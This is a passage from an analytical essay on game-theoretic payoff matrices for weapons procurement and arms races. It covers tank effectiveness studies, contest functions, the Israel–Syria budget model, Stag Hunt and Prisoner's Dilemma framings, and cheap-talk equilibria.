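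The difference between 1.30 and 1.44 is small, so the accuracy of the measure matters. Senn and Shephard (1952), in *Tank Effectiveness*, tested it on 79 battles from the Second World War, in which 601 tanks on the British side met 290 German ones. After the fighting, 495 tanks were left on the British side and 157 on the German side. The formula gave 489 and 163. The predicted survivors add up to the same total as the real ones, so the test covered only how the losses were divided between the two sides, not how heavy they would be. Senn and Shephard found no differences larger than chance could explain, but said the data were too limited for a complete validation.

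They also found that firing first was equivalent to a 30 to 50% increase in effectiveness, enough to cancel the Centurion's lead over the JS-3. A revised treatment of the rate of fire lowered that lead at 1,000 yards from 1.3 to 1.2, a change almost as large as the gap between the cells in the matrix with costs. The measure can show that a Centurion is much better than a Comet, but it is too rough to rank designs that are close in effectiveness.

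The measure leaves out mobility, which Senn and Shephard thought unlikely to matter much once a battle had begun, though they warned against ignoring it when judging a tank's overall value. Leaving it out would make the measure useless for Hone's battleships, since speed and range were two of the four options. Another report by the group, from June 1954, covers three tanks that never saw combat. *From the Vault Tank Effectiveness Conqueror Conway and Charioteer* (Tank and AFV News, 2017) expresses doubt about such reports, especially the finding that one of the three, the Charioteer, was an even match for the JS-3.

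### Filling the matrix by simulation

When a formula leaves out too much, analysts can simulate the fight many times and use the share of wins as the payoff. For many years, military staffs did something similar by hand. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Validity War Game Analysis* (1966) describes how the American services used war games to evaluate proposed weapons, and cites a RAND estimate that about 200 organisations were doing such analyses in 1963. In Britain, the weapons research establishment A.R.D.E. ran eight war games to study two guided missiles, Orange William and Malkara, in the defence of open country (*A Comparative Wargame Study of Anti-tank Systems*, 1960).

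Players can learn a good deal about how to use a missile from eight games, but eight are too few to estimate its win rate reliably. A weapon with an even chance of winning each game would win six or more out of eight about one time in seven. Reducing the typical error in a win rate to five percentage points takes about 100 games. A matrix with ten options on each side has 100 cells, so it would need about 10,000 games, which is practical only on a computer.

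*Analysis of the Synergy Between Modularity and Autonomy* (Li, Mitra and Epureanu, 2019) fills a matrix of this size for two fleets of self-driving military vehicles, one conventional and one modular. The modular vehicles are made of parts that can be swapped, so a transport vehicle can become a combat vehicle. Removing a part takes half an hour, fitting one takes an hour, and repairing a damaged one takes ten hours. In each mission, one fleet tries to deliver a convoy that meets certain requirements and the other tries to stop it.

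Li and colleagues took their data from 20 simulated contests, each lasting three years. The fleets first chose at random how much force to send, then used the records to train programs that predicted the opponent's behaviour and chose a response. The researchers sorted attacks and convoys into ten levels each. The attack levels ranged from less than half to at least four and a half times the firepower the mission called for. Each payoff is the percentage of missions a fleet won when the two sides chose a given pair of levels. For example, the weakest modular attack won 89% of the time against a convoy at the second level and 47% against one at the third.

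In a single mission, the equilibrium is for both sides to send everything they can. The strongest attack beats the strongest convoy only 49% of the time, but either side would do worse if it alone sent less. Over several missions, vehicles lost in one are not available for the next, so Li and colleagues solved the last mission first, added its payoffs to those of the mission before, and worked backwards. When the modular fleet had to attack twice and then defend, it attacked at level 8 and then at level 2, saving its strength to defend at level 10. A matrix based on a single battle leaves out the effect of losses on later missions, so it could favour a platform that wins once but has nothing left for the next fight.

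The modular fleet did better overall. Against well-prepared convoys, it won 46.9% of its attacks, compared with 33.9% for the conventional fleet. Li and colleagues attribute its success to flexibility, which let it strengthen an attack by converting idle transport vehicles and made it harder to predict. The win rates warrant some caution. The programs chose when to use each level of force, so a level's high win rate may partly reflect circumstances that were already favourable.

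The options in this game are how much force to send, and each side already has its fleet. To decide which fleet to *buy*, we need a second matrix whose cells contain the results of games like this one. Let w be the modular fleet's average percentage of wins against a conventional fleet, with each side attacking and defending equally often. Two identical fleets would each win half the time, so the first state's payoffs are:

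| | Rival buys modular | Rival buys conventional |
|---|---|---|
| **Buy modular** | 50 | w |
| **Buy conventional** | 100 − w | 50 |

If w is above 50, each state should buy the modular fleet whatever the other does. Each then wins half the time, as it would if both had kept their conventional fleets. So even if the simulation shows that the modular design is better, it gives no reason to think that either state will be stronger relative to its rival once both have bought it.

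### Weapons that work together

A cell that compares one platform with another leaves out the rest of the two arsenals. Analysts often address this by scoring every weapon and adding up the scores. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), for example, derived lethality indices for major weapons in a study covering the fourth century BC to the Korean War. O'Neill calls adding such scores questionable because some weapons complement each other and others are substitutes.

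Suppose a missile ship is worth 30 points alone and 90 with a radar aircraft to find its targets, while the aircraft is worth nothing alone. If we score each weapon by itself, the pair comes to 30 instead of 90. If we score the aircraft by the 60 points it adds to the ship, the pair correctly comes to 90, but adding a second radar aircraft would bring the total to 150, even if one aircraft can already find all the targets and the second adds nothing.

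O'Neill tried a method called the Shapley value, which divides the worth of a group among its members. A weapon's value is the average amount it adds to the group's worth, taken over every order in which the weapons could be added. The radar aircraft adds 60 if it comes after the ship and nothing if it comes before, so its value is 30. The ship adds 30 if it comes first and 90 if it comes second, so its value is 60.

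O'Neill counted the enemy's weapons as members of the group too. In most uses of the Shapley value, a new member never makes a group worth less, but an enemy weapon can. Suppose the enemy has a jammer that blinds the radar, so that the ship is again worth only 30. The values in the different cases are:

| Weapons present | Total worth | Missile ship | Each radar aircraft | Enemy jammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
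| Ship and one aircraft | 90 | 60 | 30 | – |
| Ship and two aircraft | 90 | 70 | 10 | – |
| Ship, one aircraft and jammer | 30 | 40 | 10 | −20 |

Unlike ordinary scores, the values always add up to the right total. But the aircraft has no fixed worth, since its value falls from 30 to 10 when a second aircraft or an enemy jammer appears. The values are also a poor guide to what to buy next. With two aircraft, each has a value of 10, yet losing one would leave the total unchanged and losing both would lower it by 60. O'Neill concluded that such models clarify the debate about weapons' worth but don't produce a usable measure.

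Comparing whole arsenals is safer when building a payoff matrix. Each cell should contain the result of a battle between the full arsenals the two states would have after each bought a particular platform. States with the same options may then need quite different matrices if their existing fleets differ.

### Whether one side's gain is the other's loss

A constant sum is easier to justify for payoffs based on combat than for payoffs based on sales. If every battle has a winner, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100%. O'Neill explains that military operations also have clearer aims than international politics. A commander wants to seize territory, or to destroy enemy forces while preserving his own, so analysts can often treat the game as zero-sum.

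In studies done after the Second World War of fighters defending against atomic bombers, the payoff was the probability of destroying the bomber. The analysts ignored whether the fighter survived, because a bomber that got through could destroy a city. O'Neill also describes an argument by Pugh and Mayberry about wars that end in negotiation. They argue that although both sides would benefit from a settlement, each will fight as if the war were strictly competitive because it wants the most favourable terms.

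These arguments apply once a war has begun. Buying a weapon also costs a state money, which its rival does not receive. If both states have fixed military budgets, this is not a problem, because they will spend the money on weapons anyway and the matrix can compare what each budget buys, as in the tank example. If the budgets can change, the sum of the payoffs is no longer constant. In the fleet game, if both states pay extra for modular vehicles, each still wins half the time, but both are poorer.

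The choice of weapon can also change the chance of war, so a payoff matrix containing only the chances of victory can make a weapon look worthwhile when it would leave its owner worse off. Suppose peace is worth 50 points to each state, winning a war is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing, but destruction in a war takes 40 points from each side. With equal weapons, each state has an even chance of winning, and the chance of war is 10%. Each state's expected payoff is then 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (50 − 40), or 46 points. If one state buys a weapon that raises its chance of winning to 60%, and the resulting tension raises the chance of war to 20%, its expected payoff falls to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (60 − 40), or 44, while its rival's falls to 40.

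If the same weapon deterred the rival and cut the chance of war to 5%, the buyer would expect 48.5 points and the rival 47.5, so both would gain. We cannot tell which of these cases we are in from the worth of one design against another. Fearon makes a related criticism of early arms-race models, in which states react automatically and never decide whether to attack.

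## Payoffs as a share of total military strength

If a state's spending on weapons can vary, its payoff has to account for what it spends. Another family of models gives each state a share of some prize equal to its share of the two sides' combined forces, then subtracts its spending.

In Selten and Mayberry's 1968 model, as O'Neill describes it, two countries build weapons at linear cost, so each extra unit costs the same as the last, and they share a prize according to each one's fraction of the total military force. The prize might be political compliance from the adversary or from third countries that notice who is stronger, so there need not be a war.

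A contest function turns the two states' forces into shares of a prize. If state one has strength x and state two has strength y, the simplest such function gives state one x/(x + y) of the prize. With 30 units against 10, it gets 75%. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, the same fraction can stand for the chance of winning the whole prize, and a state that cares only about its average payoff will treat the share and the chance alike. The fraction can be justified as a probability because, if luck multiplies each side's force by a random factor drawn from an exponential distribution and the larger product wins, state one wins with probability x/(x + y).

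### How much each state arms

Let V be the value of the prize, and let c₁ and c₂ be what each state pays for a unit of strength. The payoffs are:

- state one: Vx/(x + y) − c₁x
- state two: Vy/(x + y) − c₂y

Each state should keep adding to its forces until one more unit would bring in only as much as it costs. Taking derivatives, this happens when

Vy/(x + y)² = c₁ and Vx/(x + y)² = c₂.

Dividing one equation by the other gives y/x = c₁/c₂, so state one's share of the prize is c₂/(c₁ + c₂). Multiplying the first equation by x and the second by y makes their left-hand sides identical, so c₁x = c₂y. The two states therefore spend the same amount, however much their costs differ, and the one with cheaper weapons gets more strength for it. Each state's net payoff simplifies to V times the square of its share.

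When the costs are equal, each state spends V/4, so together they spend half the value of the prize. With V = 100 and a unit cost of 1, each builds 25 units, receives 50 and nets 25.

The shares always add up to one, but the sum of the net payoffs depends on how much the states arm. If both states cut their forces to 12.5 units, each still gets half the prize and now nets 37.5. But each could then gain by arming more. Against a rival with 12.5 units, a state does best with about 22.9 units, which raises its net payoff to 41.8 and cuts the rival's to 22.9. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that two such rivals have no higher authority to enforce a promise to disarm.

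In the model, a build-up by one state can also lead the other to build less, whereas in the usual picture of an arms race it provokes the other to build more. State one's best reply to a force of y is √(Vy/c₁) − y. In the example, that is 25 units against 25 but only 24 against 36, because the larger rival force makes each extra unit of State one's force less productive.

In a common version of the contest function, x^m/(x^m + y^m), the parameter m sets how much advantage the larger force gives. The smaller m is, the more luck and other factors besides force size matter. Equal rivals competing for a prize worth V each spend mV/4, so halving m halves the waste. In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate a contest function from data, which leaves the modeller to choose m.

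The unit cost of arms includes whatever the state gives up to build them. In another of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, two states divide their resources between arms and civilian production, then contest everything they have produced. With m = 1, two equal states each put half their resources into arms. If one state is twice as productive as the other in civilian work, and neither puts all its resources into arms, the more productive state ends up with only about 41% of the total output. It gives up more output for each unit of arms, so it builds fewer.

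### A platform that halves the cost

In an invented example that extends this to a choice of platform, each state can keep its present warship, which costs 1 per unit of strength, or adopt an unmanned one that costs 0.5. The states choose their platforms, see each other's choice and then decide how much to build. The prize is again worth 100.

If state one alone adopts the new ship, it gets two-thirds of the prize. Both states spend 22.2, so state one nets 44.4 and state two 11.1. If both adopt it, they spend 25 each, as before, and have twice the forces. The net payoffs, with state one's first, are:

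| | State two keeps the old ship | State two adopts the new ship |
|---|---|---|
| **State one keeps the old ship** | 25, 25 | 11.1, 44.4 |
| **State one adopts the new ship** | 44.4, 11.1 | 25, 25 |

Suppose that switching has a fixed cost, for new shipyards and training. Adopting the ship is worth 19.4 points to a state if its rival keeps the old one, and 13.9 if its rival also adopts. If the fixed cost is between 0 and about 13.9 points, the states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each adopts the new ship regardless of what the other does, and both end up worse off than if the cheaper ship had never existed. At a cost of 10, for instance, each nets 15 instead of 25.

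If neither state randomises and the fixed cost is between 13.9 and 19.4, only one state adopts the ship in equilibrium, but the payoffs do not determine which one. At a cost of 16, a lone adopter nets 28.4 and its rival 11.1, while each would net 9 if both adopted. Each state therefore gains by committing to adopt first.

If neither state can see the other's platform before deciding how much to build, adopting the new ship while the rival keeps the old one is worth less, 16.8 points instead of 19.4, because a rival that sees the new ship cuts its own force from 25 units to 22.2, while one that can't see it still builds 25. Keeping the old ship while the rival adopts is also worth less, 8.6 points instead of 11.1. A rival that expects an equal opponent builds 50 of the new units, but it would build only 44.4 if it knew it faced the old ship. Both states adopting is therefore an equilibrium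 at any fixed cost up to about 16.4, so this wasteful outcome is possible over a wider range of costs than when platforms are visible.

The result is sensitive to m, the parameter nobody had estimated. With m = 1/2 and open choices, both states are sure to adopt only if the fixed cost is below about 8.2.

A more serious limitation is that x and y are single numbers. In the model, a unit of strength is worth the same against any weapon, but the worth of a real battleship or tank design depended on which design it met. O'Neill's doubts about adding unlike weapons together apply fully here. The model works best when the new platform does the same job as the old one for less money.

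It also leaves out the possibility that cheaper weapons make war more likely. O'Neill mentions a 1977 model by Brito and Intriligator in which countries arm to increase their share of the "international pie" and larger arsenals raise the risk of war. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* uses a game in which major powers confront each other over a third country, and concludes that autonomous weapons may make war more likely, partly by lowering its economic cost.

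### The arms race between Israel and Syria

*Short-term versus long-term military planning* (Bar-El, Kagan and Tishler, 2009) applies a model of this family to the rivalry between Syria and Israel. It measures a country's security as its military capability divided by its rival's, so a country with three times its rival's capability has a security of 3, whereas the share formula would give it 75%. Each government splits its budget between weapons and civilian services. Syria can buy conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, mainly chemical and biological, while Israel can buy conventional weapons and systems designed to counter the Syrian ones.

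An earlier version of the model, by Kagan, Tishler and Weiss (2008), shows how the two kinds of weapon combine. Syria's security is

S = [βr₁^α + (1 − β)r₂^α]^(1/α),

where r₁ is Syria's stock of conventional weapons divided by Israel's, and r₂ is Syria's stock of weapons of mass destruction divided by Israel's stock of defences against them. The weight β came out at 0.37, so Syria cared more about the second ratio. The value of α, −9.9, means that one kind of weapon can hardly replace the other. At 1995 prices, Syria had about $15.4 billion of conventional weapons and $4.8 billion of the others, against Israel's $29.0 billion and $7.7 billion.

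Each government's welfare is C^w S^(1−w), where C is spending on civilian services and w is the weight it puts on them. The printed weights are 0.5 for Syria and 0.43 for Israel, but the published results fit only if these are swapped.

Bar-El and colleagues did not make the choice of weapon the main strategic decision. Their governments choose how far ahead to plan, and the purchases follow from that. A short-term planner counts only the security a weapon will provide in the current five-year period. A long-term planner also counts later periods, so it buys more. The researchers solved the model for eight periods and reported the first five, so that the approaching end of the game would not distort the comparison. The total discounted welfare, with Israel's first, was:

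| | Syria plans short-term | Syria plans long-term |
|---|---|---|
| **Israel plans short-term** | 37.5, 10.3 | 28.7, 11.2 |
| **Israel plans long-term** | 43.1, 6.9 | 31.1, 7.9 |

Each country does better by planning long-term, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both planned short-term. Bar-El and colleagues concluded that the two countries were probably buying too many weapons. They recommended an arms agreement monitored by a third party or, failing that, cheaper ways to gain an advantage, such as deception and better intelligence. They found the dilemma over a wide range of parameter values, and it is more likely when weapons wear out slowly and when governments put more weight on security and on the future. The later journal version, *Forward-looking versus shortsighted defense budget allocation* (2010), adds that slow technological progress also makes the dilemma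 more likely.

The study used real budgets, growth rates and prices, but the four pairs of numbers are outputs of the model. Nobody observed how well off Israel would have been if both governments had planned differently. The dilemma also depends heavily on how the model defines security. If two identical countries both buy more weapons, the ratio between their forces stays at one and they have less left for schools and hospitals, so over-arming follows almost from the definition. Short-sightedness is also an odd strategy, because a government would have to look well ahead to see its advantage and then ignore what it had learned.

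The parameters are also based on little data. Kagan and colleagues thought there was too little for a reliable statistical estimate, so they chose the values of the two parameters that best fitted eight data points for each country.

Bar-El and colleagues attribute the race to a "countering effect", in which each dollar one country spends on arms makes its rival buy more. The 2008 formula does not produce this effect when a country enlarges its whole arsenal in proportion. If Israel doubled both its stocks, Syria's security would halve whatever Syria bought, so Syria would have no reason to change its plans. Syria responds only to the *mix* of Israeli weapons. In this version of the model, a country can make its rival less secure without leading it to buy more arms, which is rather different from an arms race as most people understand it.

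Kagan and colleagues also used the model to estimate how much Israel would have to pay Syria to limit its weapons of mass destruction. If Syria bought no new ones for three years but kept those it had, it would need about $330 million to be as well off as before. Israel would still gain after paying, with its welfare index rising from 12.04 to 12.36. If Syria also gave up a fifth of its existing stock, the payment would rise to about $2.5 billion, and Israel would still gain. No such bargain could exist in a constant-sum game. The estimates leave out ideology and grievance, and the researchers say the true cost would be higher if these mattered.

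All of this assumes that each government knows its rival's budget, prices and priorities, and is uncertain only about what the rival is about to buy. Later models add other uncertainties. *Budget Allocation under Uncertainty and the Costs of War and Insecurity* (Shabtay and Tishler, 2012) again models Israel and Syria, but with governments that do not know whether war will come. It finds that poor countries tend to think war more probable than their richer rivals do. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) makes relative military strength uncertain and examines when a government can still offer another group a payment that guarantees peace.

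### When the size of the lead matters

The models so far depend on the ratio of the two forces. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed using the difference instead. State one's share is then

1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x))),

where k sets how much a given lead is worth. Take a lead of ten units. Under the ratio formula, it gives state one 67% of the prize if the forces are 20 and 10, but only 52% if they are 110 and 100. Under the difference formula with k = 0.04, it gives 60% in both cases.

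Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on uniform ground, between well-informed sides whose weapons stay equally effective throughout. He preferred the difference form where the loser has places to hide, information is poor or the winner gets tired, because under that form a side with no forces still keeps something. The difference form also makes an extra unit of force most valuable when the two sides are equal, which he thought matched military experience. He cites Dupuy's study of fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. In its curves, extra force was generally most valuable when the sides were close to equal, but not exactly equal. Dupuy attributed the gap to the greater effectiveness of German units.

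Whether peace without weapons is possible depends on the formula. It is impossible under the ratio form, because a state that builds a single gun against an unarmed rival takes the entire prize. Under the difference form, the first unit of strength gains a state only kV/4. In Hirshleifer's example, V is 100 and k is 0.04, so the first unit gains exactly 1, the same as its cost, and neither side arms. Each nets 50.

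The ship that halves the cost of strength starts an arms race between these two states, which previously had no reason for one. If state one alone adopts it, it builds about 44 units and takes 85% of the prize, netting 63.3 before the fixed cost of switching. State two's best response is to build nothing and keep the remaining 14.6. If both states adopt the ship, no fixed pair of force levels is stable, so they have to randomise. Their combined net payoff is then less than the 100 they had when neither was armed.

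With k = 0.02, however, the first unit of strength brings in only 0.5, so even the new ship is not worth building and neither state would pay anything to adopt it. Under the ratio form with m = 1, both states adopt the same ship whenever the fixed cost is below 13.9.

One side can also give in because it values the prize less than the other does. When Hirshleifer made the prize worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first built about 66 units and the second built none, which left the second with just under 7% of the prize. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun extended the analysis to any number of players. They found that at most one player arms when luck plays a large or moderate part. When luck plays a small part, there are various equilibria in which some players choose their forces at random, so even a rival who knew all their costs and motives could not predict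 how much they would build.

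## Payoffs as rankings of outcomes, with the rival's motives unknown

The models so far assign an amount to every outcome, such as a share of sales, the value of a tank or part of a prize. Scholars of international relations usually reduce the choice of weapons to one decision, whether to build a new weapon or forgo it, and specify only how each government ranks the four possible outcomes.

### Four arms games

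In the table, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 its worst, with Row's number first.

| | Neither builds | Only Column builds | Only Row builds | Both build | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | Both build |
| **Stag Hunt** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | Neither builds, or both build |
| **Chicken** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | Only Row builds, or only Column builds |
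| **Deadlock** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 | Both build |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state most wants to be the only one with the new weapon, but it would rather neither side build than both. Building is better whatever the rival does, so both states build and get their third choice, although they could have had their second. The name comes from a story in which two prisoners each do better by informing on the other, but both get longer sentences than if they had kept quiet.

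In the Stag Hunt, a state wants the weapon only for protection. It would prefer that neither side build, and it builds only if it expects its rival to. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters surrounding a stag. They all eat well if everyone stays in place, but a hunter who chases a passing rabbit lets the stag escape and leaves the others with nothing.

In Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each state wants to be the only one with the weapon but thinks a race even worse than falling behind. In equilibrium, one state therefore builds and the other does not. In Deadlock, each state wants the weapon so much that it prefers a race to mutual restraint, so neither would gain from an agreement not to build.

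Changing a single cost can turn one of these games into another. For example, the payoffs for the invented warship that halves the cost of military strength rank the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma if switching has a fixed cost of 10, and as in Chicken if that fixed cost is 16. A modeller who starts from a ranking therefore still has to judge how large the amounts behind it are.

A ranking can also leave out an outcome. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British Army memo of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. The memo recommended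 building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the outcome in which neither side built, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

We can nevertheless infer most of Britain's ranking from the memo. Britain preferred no railways to two, which rules out Deadlock, and its worst outcome was a Russian railway alone, which rules out Chicken. We would still need to know whether a British railway was worth its cost if Russia built nothing. If it was, Britain was in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the memo's advice was right. If it was not, Britain was in a Stag Hunt, and a believable Russian promise not to build could have saved Britain the money.

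Seeing two states build weapons may not show which game they are in, because both build in Deadlock, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a Stag Hunt between states that distrust each other. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) advises analysts who see a conflict to consider Deadlock first, as the likelier explanation, before asking why the states missed a bargain. The advice goes back to Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, which argued that neither the Prisoner's Dilemma nor the Stag Hunt is usually a good model of the conflicts it is meant to explain. Scholars had used both games to argue that much conflict comes from the lack of a world government rather than from aggressive aims. Choosing either game without evidence about what governments want assumes much of that conclusion, so some researchers have surveyed leaders about their preferences.

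### How much trust restraint needs

The Stag Hunt is the usual model of the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could also raid Germany's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies, whatever Britain intended.

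Suppose we treat the numbers in the Stag Hunt as amounts, and let r be the probability that Column will forgo the weapon. Row's average payoff is then:

- if it forgoes the weapon: 4r + 1(1 − r) = 1 + 3r
- if it builds: 3r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + r

The two are equal when r = 1/2. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the rival is more than 50% likely to show it, even though both states want the same outcome.

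The 50% threshold comes from the particular payoff numbers, not from the ranking. If being caught without the weapon were worth −6 instead of 1, the ranking would be the same, but restraint would match or beat building only if r were at least 8/9, or about 89%. Oye writes that when a game is played once, only the ranking can affect the likelihood of cooperation. That holds for equilibria in which neither state randomises, but a government that is unsure of its rival also needs to know how bad its worst outcome would be.

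Jervis thinks fear of that outcome is the main driver of the security dilemma. He cites the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters expected a catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. The two camps could have ranked the outcomes identically and still disagreed about how much the United States had to trust the Soviet Union before holding back. Jervis adds that a state able to survive being exploited can wait to see what its rival does, instead of having to choose at the same time.

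In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust makes no difference, because a government that knew its rival had stopped building weapons would still build, to get 4 instead of 3. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses this game to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons, but the reason it gives, that neither could be sure the other was not building, is how a state reasons in a Stag Hunt.

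### What repetition adds

A state may hold back even in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it expects to face the same choice again. According to Fearon, the repeated game became a common model of arms racing, with its cooperative equilibria representing arms control agreements. Suppose each state forgoes new weapons as long as the other does, but builds in every later period if the other ever builds. Let δ be the weight a state puts on the next period relative to the present one. If the numbers are amounts, restraint brings 3 in every period, while cheating brings 4 once and 2 from then on. Restraint is at least as good when

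3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), and so δ ≥ 1/2.

A period here is the time it takes to notice what the rival has done and respond. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) remark in *Arms Races and Cooperation* that if states could respond within a week, the modeller should treat the race as one game a week. If a state discounts the future by 10% a year, its weight on the next period falls to a half when the period is about six and a half years long. An agreement on warships, which take years to build in shipyards that satellites can photograph, passes this test more easily than one on weapons that a state could develop in secret for a decade.

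Detection also has to be reliable. Downs and colleagues list strategic misrepresentation, poor intelligence, and problems of interpretation and control among the uncertainties that complicate arms races. If there is a 2% chance each year of a false report that the rival has cheated, and one report ends restraint for good, restraint has a 45% chance of ending within 30 years. A milder punishment would limit the damage from mistakes but would also deter cheating less.

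Downs and colleagues compare negotiation with unilateral action and tacit bargaining, two ways of reducing an arms race without a formal agreement. They show that even a purely defensive step can lead a rival to buy more weapons. Suppose a state builds defences that make each enemy weapon 10% less effective. The rival then needs roughly 10% more weapons to do the same job, so effective force costs it about 10% more. If it responds by reducing its effective force by 10%, it has as many weapons as before. If it reduces its effective force by less than that, it buys more weapons.

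Downs and colleagues take their examples from races that did not end in war. The examples can illustrate how rivals slowed a race, but we cannot learn from them whether the same strategies failed in races that did end in war. Downs and colleagues also set aside Chicken, which they consider too unstable to represent a race in which both sides keep building.

When the game is repeated, the threat of punishment can sustain restraint but does not guarantee it, since building in every period is still an equilibrium. Repetition does not help in Deadlock, because both states prefer mutual building to mutual restraint.

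### How a small fear can spread

If both governments knew they were in a Stag Hunt, they could presumably agree not to build. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, examined what happens when each government knows its own cost of arming but not its rival's. The cost, c, may include money, political trouble at home and other things the government could have done instead. A state's payoffs are:

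| | Rival builds | Rival forgoes |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −c | μ − c |
| **Forgo** | −d | 0 |

Here μ is the gain from being the only state to build, and d is the loss from not building when the rival does. Each state's cost of building is drawn independently from the same distribution, which both states know. The highest possible cost is below d, so every state would build if it were sure its rival would.

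Suppose a state thinks its rival will build with probability p. Building gives it (1 − p)μ − c on average, and forgoing gives it −pd. It therefore builds if

c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

In an invented example, the cost of building is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across possible states, or types. The gain from building alone is 0.1, and the loss from being caught unarmed is 1.2. A state with a cost below 0.1 ranks the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma and builds regardless of what its rival does. The other 90% of types rank them as in the Stag Hunt. A state builds if c ≤ 0.1 + 1.1p, where c is its cost and p is the probability it assigns to its rival building.

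Since 10% of types are certain to build, p is at least 0.1. This is enough to make every type with a cost below 0.21 build as well. But then p is at least 0.21, so types with costs up to 0.33 also build. Continuing in this way, the share of types that build rises as follows:

0.10, 0.21, 0.33, 0.46, 0.61, 0.77, 0.95, and then everyone.

There is an 81% chance that both states would prefer that neither build, yet both are certain to build. Each state's payoff falls by 0.5 on average, and neither gains an advantage.

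Baliga and Sjöström proved that an arms race is certain if F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of types with costs no higher than c. In the example, F(c)d is 1.2c, so the condition holds. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some types forgo the weapon in equilibrium. Each state would then build only if its cost was below some cut-off. Let k be the lower of the two cut-offs. A state with a cost of exactly k is indifferent, so k = (1 − p)μ + pd, where p is the probability that its rival builds. The rival's cut-off is at least as high, so p is at least F(k). Then k is greater than F(k)d, which contradicts the condition.

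The fear spreads to everyone even if the gain from building alone is tiny, as long as it is above zero. Lowering the gain from 0.1 to 0.01 would only cut the share of types that build regardless of their rival to 1%. The other assumptions matter much more. If the gain stayed at 0.1 but the loss from being caught were 0.8 instead of 1.2, the spread would stop once a third of types were building. At a loss of 0.9, it would stop at half.

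The distribution of costs matters even more. If the gain stays at 0.1 and the loss at 1.2, but low costs are rarer, so that F(c) = c², 1% of types again build regardless. However, there is now an equilibrium in which only about 1.3% build. Fear spreads only if there are enough types at each step that are just slightly less willing to build than the ones before. Baliga and Sjöström make a related point about an earlier model by Kydd, in which states are either greedy or want only security. If greedy states are rare enough in that model, the others have no reason to arm.

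The fear must also be mutual. Suppose that in the original example, state two's cost is publicly known to be at least 0.21. State one knows that state two has little reason to build, so it can choose not to build unless its own cost is below 0.1. State two then faces only a 10% chance that its rival will build, which is too low to make it build. It is still an equilibrium for both states to build, but no longer the only one.

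### What costless talk can do

Two governments in this position might tell each other that they do not want a race, but every type has a reason to say so, because every type, including those that plan to build, wants its rival to forgo the weapon. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending them does not directly change anyone's payoffs or commit the sender to anything.

Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which talk works. Each state says either "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding whether to build. The types fall into three groups:

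- Very tough types, which have the lowest costs, say Dove but build anyway.
- Fairly tough types, with slightly higher costs, say Hawk.
- Normal types, which have the highest costs, say Dove and forgo the weapon if the rival also says Dove.

If both say Hawk, neither builds. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both build.

A fairly tough state says Hawk, even though this usually leads to a race, because it then always knows what its rival will do. It is willing to hold back, but its cost of building is low, so its main concern is not to be caught unarmed. A very tough state does not need to know this, because it will build weapons whatever its rival says. It says Dove to keep its rival unarmed. A normal state says Dove because building is expensive for it and it is prepared to take a risk on peace. Once the fairly tough states have said Hawk, too few of the remaining states have costs just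 above those of the very tough ones for the fear to spread.

Baliga and Sjöström proved that talk can bring the probability of a race close to zero if the gain from building alone is small enough. "Small enough" turns out to be demanding. With costs still spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a loss of 1.2, solving their equations gives:

| Gain from building alone | Very tough | Fairly tough | Normal | Chance that neither builds |
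|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 15% | 5% | 80% | 63% |
| **0.001** | 6% | 1.5% | 92% | 85% |
| **0.0001** | 2% | 0.5% | 97% | 95% |

Without talk, every type builds in all three cases, so talk is a large improvement. But when the gain is 0.01, about one in six states that say Dove are lying. This kind of talk works only when the gain is below about 0.08, and at the original gain of 0.1 the equations have no solution.

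Baliga and Sjöström match the three groups to historical cases. They describe Britain as a sincere dove in 1912, when it sought to avoid a race in battleships, and Germany as a hawk. In the 1930s, Hitler was an insincere dove who signed a naval agreement limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one without intending to respect it. Ronald Reagan took a hawkish line towards the Soviet Union and later concluded successful arms control talks. These labels depend on knowing how each case ended, so the cases illustrate the equilibrium but do not test it.

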